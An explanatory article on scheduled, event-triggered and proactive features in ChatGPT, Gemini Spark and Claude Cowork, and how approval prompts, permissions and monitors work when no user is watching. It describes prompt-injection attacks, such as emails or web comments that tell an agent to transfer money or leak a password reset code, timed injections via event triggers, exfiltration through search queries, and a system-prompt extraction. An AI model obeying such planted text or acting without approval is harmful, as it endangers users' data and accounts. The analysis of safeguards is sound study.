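# Scheduled tasks and proactive features in AI assistants: what changes when no user is present

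## How an assistant runs without a user present

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on a large language model, a system that learns from text and responds to the text it receives. For their first years, they worked only when someone typed a request, and that person was usually still at the screen when the answer came. Since January 2025, their makers have added features that start work at a set hour, when a message arrives, or on a subject the assistant selects. These features produce *unattended runs*, which start and finish with no user watching, unlike *attended runs*, which the user starts and follows.

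### From chatbot to agent

A plain chatbot returns text, and nothing else changes until somebody acts on it. An agent adds tools to the same kind of model. A tool is a function, such as a web search or a command that opens a file, that the model calls by writing a request in a fixed format. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software for running such agents and distinguishes them from chatbots by their side effects, since an agent may change files, run commands or call other services. The design separates the action the model proposes from the action the host program authorises, and permission settings govern which proposals are authorised.

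Many tools use *connected apps*, which are outside accounts, such as Gmail or the workplace messenger Slack, that the user lets the assistant read or act in. A *read action* only retrieves information, such as by searching an inbox, while a *write action* changes something or sends something out, such as a reply to an email. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, a guide to the company's agent for office work, treats write tools as riskier because they can have unintended effects. An organisation can allow one type of action without the other. For example, Anthropic lets account owners permit Claude to search and summarise email but block it from sending any.

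Even a web task that sounds like pure research may give away a user's information. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, Spark, an agent that works in the background of the Gemini app, can share a user's name, files and preferences with the sites it visits.

### Four ways a run can start

The simplest trigger is a timer. A *scheduled task* is a saved instruction that the assistant carries out at a set time, once or repeatedly. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* gives the example of a task that looks through email, calendar and stored files every day at 7 a.m., then suggests what to deal with first.

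A *monitoring task* also runs on a schedule, but it checks for a change and notifies the user only if it finds one. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* gives the example of searching Gmail every hour for news of a delivered package. Most such checks produce no notification, but the model still does the reading each time, and OpenAI notes that a run can use up part of the user's allowance even when it posts no update.

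An *event-triggered task* runs a saved instruction when something happens in a connected app. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* give the example of a user who asks for a draft of next steps whenever a client leaves feedback in a Slack channel. Anyone whose message meets the task's conditions can trigger it, so outsiders can influence when the assistant runs. ChatGPT allows each user up to 30 event-triggered runs an hour and 720 a day.

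The last trigger is the assistant's own initiative. In a *proactive feature*, the assistant chooses what to look into or raise without a specific request. ChatGPT Pulse (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse*, 2025) did research each night on subjects it picked from the user's chats, memory and feedback, and showed the findings as cards the next day.

A proactive feature may still run on a timer. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, uses a *heartbeat*, a periodic signal that starts the agent so it can check its sources and decide whether to act. The default interval in OpenClaw's documentation is usually 30 minutes. The user can supply a checklist of what to check. Without one, the agent still runs, and the model chooses what to check.

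### Timeline

ChatGPT gained these triggers in a different order, with the assistant's own initiative coming second, and its rivals added theirs alongside.

- **14 January 2025.** OpenAI began a beta of Tasks for paying ChatGPT subscribers, with reminders and recurring requests, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *ChatGPT’s autonomous capabilities expand with scheduled tasks and reminders* (2025).
- **July 2025.** OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which works through websites and documents on its own virtual computer. At launch OpenAI promised that it would request permission before actions of consequence.
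- **25 September 2025.** Pulse opened as a preview for mobile users on the Pro plan.
- **2026.** Anthropic added scheduled tasks to Claude Cowork, which TechRadar covered.
- **19 May 2026.** Google announced Gemini Spark. Brown (2026), in *Gemini Spark is a 'proactive' AI agent to manage your Gmail*, reported Google's promise that spending money and sending emails would not happen automatically.
- **17 June 2026.** OpenAI gave scheduled tasks a page of their own and introduced monitoring tasks, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks*. In the same month it announced the end of Pulse and, in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, directed users to scheduled tasks for their daily briefing.
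- **25 August 2026.** ChatGPT tasks became able to respond to Gmail, Slack and the code-hosting site GitHub. Free users could now keep up to three active scheduled tasks.
- **29 September 2026.** OpenAI introduced dots, always-on agents that continue working between conversations. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, set them against Muse, a competing product from Meta.
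- **28 October 2026.** Dots began to text some users unprompted.
- **2 December 2026.** OpenAI extended dots from the Pro plan to the cheaper Plus plan, as Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reported.

### A morning digest, watched and unwatched

Suppose a user wants a summary of the night's email, with routine messages answered and replies to difficult ones drafted. If the user is present, they type the request at breakfast, deciding that the work should happen today and in what form. The assistant searches the mailbox and opens forty messages, which adds their text to the model's input alongside the request. The user can follow along and stop the run if the assistant opens something odd. The assistant then lists what it plans to do, such as answering three messages and archiving the newsletters, and the user removes one of the three replies. Before sending a supplier a reply that confirms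 a delivery date, the assistant shows the text and waits for the user's approval. At the end, the user reads the summary, sees that it omits a message from the landlord, and asks again.

A person could step in at five points here: when the task starts, when the assistant reads material, when it plans, when it acts and when it delivers the result. If the user schedules the same request for 7 a.m. and sleeps until nine, they can't step in at any of these points until they wake up.

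| Point | What remains when nobody is there |
|---|---|
| Start | The user chose the wording and the hour at set-up, and can pause the task between runs. Nobody considers whether it should run this morning. |
| Material read | The user chose which apps to connect. Nobody sees a strange message as the assistant opens it. |
| Plan | The user agreed to a general instruction. Nobody sees what the assistant intends to do with this morning's email. |
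| Action | Nothing remains, unless the software holds the action until the user returns. |
| Result | The user can read everything, two hours late. A draft can still go in the bin; a sent reply cannot come back. |

Some of these losses have partial substitutes. A ChatGPT user reviews the trigger, condition and prompt of an event-triggered task before saving it. Claude proposes a name, schedule and instructions for the user to confirm. The user therefore approves an instruction before the email it will apply to has been written. Spark keeps a list of the files it opened or changed, which helps in tracing a mistake afterwards.

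Checking a scheduled task's output after it runs is less useful if the assistant can act on its mistakes. An error in a morning digest that only summarises emails stays on the screen until someone corrects it, but an assistant that can also send emails may already have given a supplier the wrong delivery date. Anthropic advises users to start with summaries, check the output after each run, and not schedule tasks that send messages, make purchases or do other things that are hard to undo.

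### Approval prompts with no one to answer them

The click before the supplier's email answers an *approval prompt*, a request that the user allow a particular action before it happens. A *standing permission* is approval the user gives in advance, so later actions of the same kind go ahead without a prompt.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that control when ChatGPT asks the user before using an app. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT asks before reading an app's information or changing anything. "Allow read actions" lets it read without asking, and "Allow low-risk actions" also lets it make minor changes. "Allow all actions", available only for some apps and accounts, removes the additional prompts for every action the app supports. When prompted, a user can approve the single action or, on some personal accounts, choose "Always allow" to give standing permission.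 OpenAI lists sending a message, deleting a file, changing who has access to something and buying something among the actions that may lead to further review.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, defines an always-on agent by what it retains from earlier sessions, including permissions and credentials, whether or not it runs continuously. The survey notes that a stored credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse. It also finds that the literature focuses more on how agents accumulate and retrieve such records than on how to govern or withdraw them.

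In an attended run an approval prompt costs a few seconds. At 7 a.m., with the user asleep, no answer will come, so whoever designs the feature has to settle beforehand what the software does next. Makers have settled it differently:

- A ChatGPT scheduled task pauses until the user reviews the action. In some parts of the product, ChatGPT may refuse a sensitive action outright instead of asking.
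- In Claude Cowork, a task that needs a tool set to "Always ask" may wait for the user or finish without the tool, according to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*.
- Cowork also has a mode in which Claude reviews each action for safety in the user's place. That review skips any connected tool that the user has set to "Always allow", unless the tool carries a label marking it as destructive.
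- Routines in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, show no approval prompts during a run, as Anthropic states in the product's documentation.

If the run waits for approval, a person stays involved in the decision, but the digest may sit half finished until nine, and a user who finds it stalled every morning has a good reason to press "Always allow". If the run finishes without the tool, the digest has a gap that its reader may not notice. Removing the prompts makes the run dependable but moves the whole decision to set-up, and the person who decides then may not be the person who relies on the run. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that agents built by organisations inside ChatGPT need human approval for write actions by default, but that the agent's author can change this.

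### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is text placed in material an assistant reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. Anthropic gives the example of an email in a user's inbox telling Claude to disregard its earlier instructions and transfer $1,000. Such an attack requires an assistant that can both read material from sources the user doesn't trust and take actions that could harm the user. An assistant preparing a morning digest nearly always meets the first condition, since strangers can send email, and its permissions determine whether it meets the second.

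### Does absence change the risk, or only the permissions?

Unattended runs may be dangerous because nobody is there to catch a mistake or an attack as it happens. The danger may instead come from what the assistant is allowed to read and do, in which case a run with the same permissions is about as dangerous whether or not a user is present.

Google calls active supervision the most important protection when using Spark, and warns that a user who is offline when a schedule runs may be unable to stop an unintended action. Anthropic asks for extra care with scheduled tasks because users cannot monitor them in real time. But it also tells people watching Cowork not to expect to validate every command, and acknowledges that Claude could act on an injected instruction before they notice. If a user would have missed a harmful action anyway, their absence makes little difference. Their absence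 also doesn't affect risks that the task's limits rule out, so a digest that cannot send email won't send one by mistake even when nobody is watching.

A test of how a user's absence affects an assistant would keep the permissions fixed and vary only whether someone is watching. Comparing products doesn't isolate that effect, because makers often change the permission prompts when they remove the user, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's routines.

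A developer could address the question in a *system card* or a *safety framework*. A system card is the developer's published report on the risks, tests and safeguards of a model or product. A safety framework is its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it must do before deployment. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks run on models the service already offers, so a new way to trigger them can reach users without a new model for a system card to describe.

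## ChatGPT scheduled tasks: from reminders in 2025 to event triggers in 2026

ChatGPT's scheduled tasks began as reminders and short briefings delivered as notifications. By the end of August 2026, they could also check a user's email every hour, act in outside accounts, and start work when someone else sent a message.

### The January 2025 beta

Subscribers had to choose "4o with scheduled tasks" from ChatGPT's list of models to try the beta, according to the Apple news site MacTrast. They could then type a request that included a time, or use a tasks page under the profile menu. Each user could have up to ten active tasks. OpenAI limited the beta to the Plus, Pro and Team plans, and said it would eventually offer tasks to anyone with an account.

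ChatGPT scheduled tasks by calling a tool. The programmer Willison got ChatGPT to print part of its system prompt, the instructions that a developer places ahead of a user's messages, and it included instructions for the scheduling tool (*ChatGPT reveals the system prompt for ChatGPT Tasks*, 2025). If a user asked for a reminder in five minutes, ChatGPT saved a prompt and ran it five minutes later. Willison's test reminder arrived by email, and other users could receive push notifications on their phones.

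In the beta, tasks ran whether or not the user was online, according to Popular Science's *How to use tasks and reminders inside ChatGPT*. The work was modest. Examples from Data Phoenix, an AI news site, included listing local events every Friday and checking plane ticket prices each month. The beta couldn't search continuously in the background, so a user couldn't ask it to watch a website and report changes as they happened. ChatGPT could suggest tasks based on earlier conversations, but they became active only if the user approved them.

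### What OpenAI published about risk

OpenAI's three-paragraph release note for the beta describes the feature, lists the eligible plans and refers readers to a help article. It contains no warning about errors or misuse and no link to a system card. OpenAI's *Entering our agentic era and a blueprint for economic growth* (2025), a newsletter for educators from the same week, suggests using tasks for a weekly news briefing or a daily 15-minute workout. It links to two press articles on the start of OpenAI's "agentic era" and does not discuss risk either.

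When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, five months after Tasks, it explained that the product used the same underlying model as o3 and referred readers to the o3 system card for safety details. The note for Tasks had no similar sentence, though it could have directed users to the documentation for GPT-4o. That would probably have helped little, since a report on a model need not cover what happens when its prompts run with no user present.

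Web searches about Tasks turned up no system card for it, but none of them were specifically for a system card, so one may exist.

The lack of a warning mattered less in January 2025 than it would later. OpenAI's examples all ended in a message to the user, and Gmail did not become a connected app for deep research, ChatGPT's mode for compiling long reports with citations, until June 2025. If a task failed in the beta, the user got a wrong briefing or no reminder. That could still hurt someone relying on the reminder to renew a passport, but it would not send anything to a third party. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Tasks* (2025), a guide for workplace users, still recommended the feature for nudges and "lightweight automations".

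### From periodic checks to event triggers

The feature then changed little in public until 17 June 2026, when OpenAI added a page to ChatGPT's sidebar where users could see when each task would next run, and pause, edit or delete it. OpenAI said that tasks had become faster and more reliable, and that unattended tasks might pause automatically after a period of inactivity. This puts some limit on how long a forgotten task keeps running, though OpenAI didn't say how long the period was.

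The same release added monitoring tasks, which lifted part of the beta's restriction on watching for changes. According to the technology news site CMOtech, these tasks still relied on periodic checks, at most once an hour. A monitoring task can use information from earlier runs to identify what has changed, and it can stop when it meets an end condition, such as the delivery of a package.

A user who expects a briefing at 7 a.m. will notice if it doesn't arrive. But when a user has asked to hear only about changes and hears nothing, they can't tell whether nothing changed, the check failed, or ChatGPT wrongly judged a message unimportant. They can open the task's run history to find out, but the feature is meant to make such checking unnecessary. TechRadar's *I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went* describes letting ChatGPT watch the inbox and no longer checking email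 at all.

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that takes on longer jobs and produces documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and made scheduled tasks part of it. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* lists OpenAI's examples, which include refreshing a meeting agenda from new Slack messages and updating a presentation when feedback arrives by email. If the agent misread that feedback, the error would end up in a presentation that other people may use. OpenAI emphasised that users decide what the agent can access and when it needs their approval.

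Event triggers followed on 25 August. A task in ChatGPT Work could now respond to a new message in Gmail or a Slack channel, or to activity on a GitHub pull request (a proposed change to a software project). That day, OpenAI also let Work carry out jobs on some websites that require a login. The user signs in once, and the session may stay open for later tasks. OpenAI promised that Work would always ask for confirmation before consequential steps such as payments or reservations.

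Engadget's *Free accounts can now access ChatGPT's upgraded task scheduling tool* reported that OpenAI also let users share tasks. The recipient gets the instructions and the schedule but none of the creator's data, and runs a separate copy through their own connected apps. The recipient's assistant therefore follows instructions someone else wrote, using the recipient's permissions. OpenAI has recipients review the task before they schedule it, but a careless reader could still accept a badly written or malicious one. Later edits to the original don't change the recipient's copy, so its author can't alter the task after the recipient has agreed to it.

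### Team tasks and dots

On 29 September, OpenAI added two features that went further beyond reminders saved by a single user. The first was team tasks, which let several employees maintain one recurring job. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* give the example of a weekly progress update that ChatGPT posts to an approved Slack channel. A team owner can set up a shared connection to a company tool, and authorised teammates can then edit the instructions. ChatGPT may therefore use access granted by one person to follow instructions written by another.

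The second was dots, OpenAI's always-on agents. A dot runs on GPT-6 Astra and has its own computer in the cloud. The user sets a goal, connects the apps the dot needs and defines what it may do unprompted. OpenAI had released Astra earlier that month with extra monitoring that looks for cases where an agent may have misunderstood its instructions, and that can pause or stop the conversation until the user reviews it. This monitoring does some of the checking that a person watching the screen would do. OpenAI's announcement of the monitoring gives no figures for how many misunderstandings it catches or misses.

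When dots began texting users in October, OpenAI reported that it had used its own models and outside security firms for extensive penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system. The testing concerned the texting service and its provider, and OpenAI's note gives no results. Even so, OpenAI published less about safety in its release note for Tasks.

OpenAI's November 2026 release notes, *Notas de lançamento*, describe a wallet that lets a dot pay with a saved card. Before each payment, the user reviews the seller, items, total and card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. A dot can therefore compare hotels overnight, but it can't book one through the wallet until the user approves the payment.

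### How often tasks can run

OpenAI's limits in late November 2026 depend on the user's plan:

| Plan | Active tasks | Most frequent schedule | Event triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 3 | Once a day | No |
| Go | 3 | OpenAI doesn't specify | No |
| Plus | 5 | Once an hour | Yes |
| Business, Edu | 10 | Once an hour | Yes |
| Pro, Enterprise | 15 | Once an hour | Yes |

Free users choose a broad window, such as morning or night, while users on eligible paid plans can set exact times. Plus subscribers have half as many task slots as in the beta, but each task can now do much more. A Pro user who fills all fifteen slots with hourly tasks gets 360 runs a day.

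ChatGPT limits each user to 30 event-triggered runs an hour and 720 a day across all their tasks. It may group several events into one run, so 720 runs could cover more than 720 messages. Few people will come near the cap with a task that responds only to one client's emails, but a task that responds to every message in a busy Slack channel could get much closer.

### What the permission settings do to an unattended run

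Suppose the morning digest from the previous section runs at 7 a.m. and includes a reply to the supplier. OpenAI's descriptions of the four permission settings lead to these results:

| Setting | What happens at 7 a.m. |
|---|---|
| Always ask | The run pauses before it reads any email. The user wakes to a request for approval and no digest. |
| Allow read actions | ChatGPT reads the email and can write the digest. It pauses before sending the reply. |
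| Allow low-risk actions | ChatGPT can write the digest and make minor changes. It may ask before sending the reply, or refuse to send it. |
| Allow all actions | ChatGPT can send the reply before the user wakes. |

Under the strictest setting, a scheduled run can't read from a connected app until the user returns, which defeats the purpose of scheduling it. "Allow read actions" suits a digest well, because the run can finish everything except the step that affects other people.

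With "Allow low-risk actions", it is harder for a user to predict what ChatGPT will do overnight. OpenAI gives examples of actions that may need extra review, but doesn't list the actions that count as low-risk.

OpenAI warns that "Allow all actions" carries elevated risk, and does not offer it as a standard default for a whole account or workspace. Someone with two accounts in the same app can choose a different setting for each, such as allowing more in a test account than in a work account.

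A user can also loosen the rules in an approval prompt. If the user approves a reply with "Allow once", the task will pause again at the next reply. If the user chooses "Always allow", the task will no longer pause for supported actions of that kind, even in runs the user never sees. The prompt may also offer a narrower standing permission that covers only low-risk actions.

OpenAI doesn't offer "Always allow" to members of managed workspaces for these app actions, or to anyone for actions that need additional safety review. Choosing "Always allow" also doesn't override limits set by a workspace or the outside service.

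Many ordinary users can still turn off the pause for approval, and they may have more reason to do so for an event-triggered task than for a digest that stalls. OpenAI tells users whose event-triggered task has stopped responding to check for a paused task or a pending approval, so one unanswered prompt may keep the task from handling later messages.

OpenAI's guide *Set up scheduled tasks* is more cautious. It has the user run the job once in an ordinary chat, correct the result, and only then schedule it. The sample task prepares briefs for the day's meetings, and its instructions tell ChatGPT not to send messages or change calendar events. Because the user is present for the trial run, they can catch a bad instruction before it repeats, but the trial can't show how ChatGPT will handle an unusual email that arrives the following week.

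The ban on sending messages in that example is also weaker than a permission setting, because it is a sentence in a prompt and works only if the model follows it. With "Allow read actions", the surrounding software stops the message and waits for the user even if the model has misread its instructions or followed someone else's, so a careful user would want both the ban and the setting.

An app stays connected even if the user later tightens its permissions. OpenAI says that permissions control when ChatGPT asks before using its access, and that the access lasts until the user disconnects the account or an administrator disables the app.

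### How an outsider's message starts a run

With a timer, the user decides when ChatGPT reads the inbox. A stranger can email a prompt injection, but ChatGPT won't read it until the next scheduled run, and the stranger may not know when that is. An event trigger removes that delay because the email can start the run that processes it. The stranger can therefore choose a time when the user is likely to be asleep.

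The user's conditions determine who can trigger a task. A Gmail task can respond to all new messages or filter them by sender or subject. A sender filter restricts the trigger to mail that appears to come from a particular address. A subject filter gives much less protection, since anyone who guesses the right words can type them. In Slack, the user has to add ChatGPT to each channel it monitors, so anyone who can post there can trigger the task. On GitHub, who can trigger it depends on who can open or comment on a pull request, which in a public project may be almost anyone.

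An attacker can also try repeatedly, up to the hourly cap, because each email that meets the condition is another chance to find wording that works. The same emails could use up the cap and crowd out real messages, although ChatGPT groups events, which may reduce the effect. OpenAI doesn't explain what happens to events beyond the cap.

App permissions limit what a successful attack can do here, as in any other run, but even a task with read-only access may leak data. OpenAI states that ChatGPT can use information from connected apps to inform its web searches, so details from an email may leave the account in a search query. An injected instruction could try to send data out this way without any write action.

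OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode, which it extended to all logged-in users on 4 June 2026, restricts access to the web and outside services to make it harder for a prompt injection to extract data. OpenAI's announcement mentions live browsing, deep research and agent mode as examples of what the setting restricts, but not scheduled tasks. The help page for scheduled tasks doesn't mention Lockdown Mode or prompt injection, even though it explains how to make an incoming email start a run.

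### A task the user didn't request, and a warning about health data

In the 2025 beta, ChatGPT could suggest a task but needed the user's approval to activate it. OpenAI has since made an exception for ChatGPT Finances, a feature for reviewing spending and investments. When someone connects a bank or other financial account, OpenAI may create a task called "Weekly finances update". People who already used Finances may get a single notification that the task has been added. Anyone who doesn't want it has to pause or delete it.

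The task probably does little harm. ChatGPT Finances can't move money, pay bills or place trades, and many of its users would choose a weekly summary. But users now decide whether they want the task after it first runs, not before. OpenAI's help page includes the question "Why did I receive a Weekly finances update I did not create?", which suggests that some people were surprised. If OpenAI applied the same approach to a task that could send messages, the task could send them for a user who missed the notification and never agreed to it.

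OpenAI tells customers of ChatGPT for Healthcare, its version for medical organisations, not to use event-triggered tasks to send, store or process protected health information. It turns these tasks off by default in that version and excludes them from its Business Associate Agreement, the contract that US health privacy law requires when a company handles patient information for a medical provider.

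An organisation may find that instruction difficult to follow because staff can't control what patients write in an email. If an administrator enables event triggers and an employee sets one to respond to every new message, a patient's description of their symptoms could start a run that OpenAI has told the organisation not to allow. Limiting the trigger to certain senders would help, but leaving event triggers off would be safer.

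OpenAI makes a similar distinction between timed and event-triggered tasks for personal accounts. A scheduled task can use information from ChatGPT Health or ChatGPT Finances where those features are available, but neither is a supported source for an event-triggered task. OpenAI does not give its reasons, which may be technical or contractual.

### How small failure rates add up

An assistant that rarely makes a mistake can still be likely to make one if it runs often enough. Suppose each run has a probability *p* of going wrong, and that the outcome of one run has no effect on the others. The chance that a single run goes right is 1 − *p*. The chance that all *n* runs go right is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one failure is:

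1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The failure rates below are invented to show how the formula behaves. OpenAI's help pages and release notes for scheduled tasks do not include measured failure rates.

| Runs | How they might arise | Chance of at least one failure if 1 run in 1,000 fails | If 1 run in 10,000 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A daily task for a month | 3% | 0.3% |
| 720 | An hourly task for 30 days, or one day at the event cap | 51% | 7% |
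| 8,760 | An hourly task for a year | More than 99.9% | 58% |

A user who tested the task once, as OpenAI recommends, would almost certainly see it succeed at either rate. A single test would catch an instruction that fails every time but would rarely reveal a fault that appears once in a thousand runs.

The two ways of reaching 720 runs give the same probability but leave the user very different amounts of time to respond. With an hourly task, the user has a month to read the results, notice a problem and correct the instructions. At the event cap, all 720 runs happen within a day, and if they were evenly spread, a third would fall in an eight-hour night.

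The assumption that runs fail independently is a strong one. Runs of the same task share the same wording, model and connected apps, so a fault in any of these may affect many runs at once. Shared causes can therefore make failures rarer for most users and much more frequent for a few. In an extreme case, one task in 1,000 is badly worded and fails on every run, while the other 999 never fail. The average failure rate is still one run in 1,000, but a user with a single task now has only a 0.1% chance of seeing any failure in a month, and the user with the faulty task sees all 720 runs fail.

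Deliberate attacks don't fit the formula either. An attacker who sends thirty emails can change the wording each time and keep whatever seems to work, so the probability of success may rise with each attempt. If the permissions block an action, the probability for that action may be zero no matter how many runs there are.

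## ChatGPT agent: recurring runs in a product with a system card

OpenAI did publish failure rates for ChatGPT agent, another product that could repeat a task on a schedule. The agent launched on 17 July 2025 with a system card. Unlike the Tasks beta, it ran on a new model, a relative of o3 built for agent work.

### What the agent could do

The agent combined deep research with Operator, an earlier product that could click, scroll and type on websites. The new agent had a visual browser, a text-only browser for simpler lookups, a terminal for running code, and access to connected apps such as Gmail. Most jobs took 5 to 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*. On-screen narration showed what the agent was doing, and the user could interrupt it or wait for a phone notification.

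At launch, the agent could mainly just read data from connected apps. It could summarise an inbox through the Gmail connection, but to act in the account it had to use the Gmail website, where the user took over the browser to log in. The browser kept its cookies between sessions, so a later run might start already logged in.

OpenAI's launch post covered recurring runs in one sentence, which said that users could schedule a completed task to repeat, such as a metrics report every Monday morning. Once a task had finished, users clicked a clock icon and chose a daily, weekly or monthly schedule. Each scheduled run counted towards the monthly message limit, which was 40 on the Plus plan and 400 on Pro, so a daily task used about three-quarters of a Plus subscriber's allowance.

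On the same help page, OpenAI told users to monitor the agent and stop a task immediately if something seemed suspicious. It gave no separate advice for scheduled runs, when the user might be asleep.

### Safeguards and test results

OpenAI acknowledged at launch that ChatGPT agent carried more overall risk than its predecessors. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers three risks specific to the product: prompt injection, mistakes by the agent, and harmful requests from the user.

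To limit mistakes, OpenAI trained the agent to show an approval prompt before completing an action with outside effects, such as a purchase or an email. In tests, the agent asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI considers this an underestimate, because the test wrongly counted many correct runs as failures. Among the most serious actions, the agent asked 100% of the time before changing permissions or completing a financial transaction, and 99.9% of the time before sending high-stakes messages. It also passed all eight manual tests of whether it would share sensitive data by mistake.

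Watch Mode, a stricter form of supervision, paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation. It turned on when the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task. OpenAI published no test results for Watch Mode, so outsiders can't tell how reliably it recognised a sensitive site or an absent user.

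OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse some requests altogether. It refused 98.5% of tasks that invaded someone's privacy and 97.0% of prohibited financial tasks such as gambling. It refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, a lower rate than either version of Operator that OpenAI tested (92% and 98%).

Against prompt injection, OpenAI combined training with automated monitors and limits on the agent's tools. The training produced these results, where a higher score means the agent resisted more attacks:

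| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring planted instructions or attempts to extract data, text browser | 99.5% | Not given | Not given |
| Ignoring planted instructions, visual browser | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Not leaking data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Not fetching private data and then leaking it | 67% | 58% | 75% |

The agent was good at ignoring stray instructions but much weaker against attacks designed to steal data, and it scored below the o3 version of Operator on both leak tests. It failed the last test a third of the time. The attack in that test closely matches the example on OpenAI's help page, in which a comment on a restaurant website tells the agent to find a password reset code in Gmail and send it to an attacker.

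These scores probably overstate how often an attack would have worked on a real user. OpenAI based the visual-browser tests on scenarios its testers found while trying to break the agent, and it tested the model without the monitors and approval prompts. The card contains no figures for how many injections the monitors caught. OpenAI did publish such figures for its monitors against biological misuse, one of which caught 84% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult test.

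### Which safeguards need a person

OpenAI's card groups the safeguards by risk. Sorting them by whether they need a user gives a different picture:

| Safeguard | Does it need a user? | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Watch Mode | Yes, throughout the sensitive part of the task | None |
| Approval prompts | The agent can ask alone, but only a user can answer | Asked in 91.0% of relevant cases |
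| Trained resistance to prompt injection | No | 67% to 99.5% |
| Monitors and filters for prompt injection | No | None |
| Trained refusals | No | 89% to 98.5% |
| Limits on the terminal's network access | No | None |
| Memory switched off | No | None |

The terminal could download images and certain datasets but could not send requests freely, which made it harder to use for stealing data. OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's memory so that a prompt injection could not extract stored information about the user. Both limits work equally well when no user is present.

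Most of the protection against prompt injection therefore remains when the user leaves. Protection against mistakes depends much more on the user, because the card's summary lists only approval prompts and Watch Mode for that risk. If the agent asks before sending an email and the software waits for an answer, a wrong message still won't go out while the user is away. But if the agent fails to ask during an overnight run, there is no user reading the narration who might notice and stop it.

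Some mistakes never trigger an approval prompt. On a test of short factual questions, the agent gave wrong answers 7.9% of the time, compared with 4.6% for o3 with browsing. OpenAI found that some of these answers may have exposed flaws in its marking scheme, so the true gap could be smaller. A wrong figure in a Monday metrics report changes nothing outside the report, so the agent has no reason to request approval before writing it, and the user has to find the error by reading the report.

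### Whether the card covers scheduled runs

The system card does not mention scheduled, recurring or unattended runs. OpenAI published the card on the same day as the launch post that announced scheduling, and the post refers readers to the card for more on safety.

The description of Watch Mode comes closest to addressing runs with no user present, because it covers a user who leaves during a task. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the user counts as inactive if nobody is there when the run starts. It also doesn't specify how long the agent waits for an answer to an approval prompt, or what it does if none comes. A scheduled run that only read Gmail through the app connection might never have triggered Watch Mode, since OpenAI describes the mode only for the visual browser.

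There is a good case for applying the test results to scheduled runs anyway. OpenAI counted a scheduled run as an ordinary use of the agent, and nothing in its launch post or help page suggests that scheduled runs used a different model or had fewer monitors. The injection tests measured what the model did when it encountered a hostile page, which doesn't depend on a user stepping in. The approval test measured whether the agent asked for approval, so a user's absence would not change that score either.

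When OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with an agent mode, in October 2025, its launch post mostly referred readers to the ChatGPT agent system card for information about prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained about this and was disappointed by the lack of detail about Atlas itself. Moving an agent into the user's own browser is arguably a bigger change than scheduling its runs, but a similar complaint would apply to scheduling.

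Some of the agent's safeguards involve the user, which supports reading the system card as a description of attended use. OpenAI's launch post lists the user's ability to pause the agent or take over as a protection against prompt injection. In Sequoia Capital's interview with the product team, *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Isa Fulford of OpenAI said that the user initiated every agent task and that acting without a request was a goal for the future. This is weak evidence about scheduling, since a person who sets up a weekly report has also initiated it, but it does suggest that the team pictured the agent working from a user's request.

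The test results also don't account for repetition. Suppose a daily task visits a page with a planted instruction, and the agent has a 5% chance of following it on each visit, in line with its 95% score in the visual browser. If the runs fail independently, the chance that it follows the instruction at least once in 30 days is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. OpenAI doesn't report how often a repeated attack succeeded.

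The results are therefore reasonable evidence about how the agent handled a hostile page in a single scheduled run, but much weaker evidence that a scheduled run was safe overall. OpenAI did not report testing what happened when the agent needed a user and nobody was there. Testing a few scheduled runs with unanswered approval prompts would have provided much of the missing evidence.

### From Watch Mode to working alone

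OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent. Its help page, *ChatGPT agent*, still described a working product in June 2026. Some subscribers then lost access without knowing why. One of them, Bradleycooper, asked on OpenAI's forum whether the company had removed it without notice, in a thread titled *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*. A reply signed "Mark G." said that its availability was under investigation. By about mid-August, OpenAI had added a notice to the help page that the product was no longer available and that users should turn to ChatGPT Work. The page doesn't explain what happened to tasks that people had already scheduled.

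ChatGPT Work's browser was more restricted at first. An early version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* told users to keep to public websites that required no sign-in or payment. Anything like Watch Mode was less necessary while the browser had no access to private accounts. On 25 August 2026, OpenAI opened the browser to some signed-in websites and invited users to hand off a task and "step away while it keeps working".

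In July 2025, Watch Mode would pause the agent in an email account if the user left the conversation. OpenAI has since reversed that approach. The current version of its *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that work can continue after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone, and it does not mention Watch Mode. OpenAI had written in the system card that it might revisit the mode as it improved other safeguards.

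ChatGPT still asks for approval before steps such as payments, and by default it also asks before visiting a new website. A user can instead choose "Auto approve", which lets ChatGPT check the address itself and ask only if the site seems unsafe.

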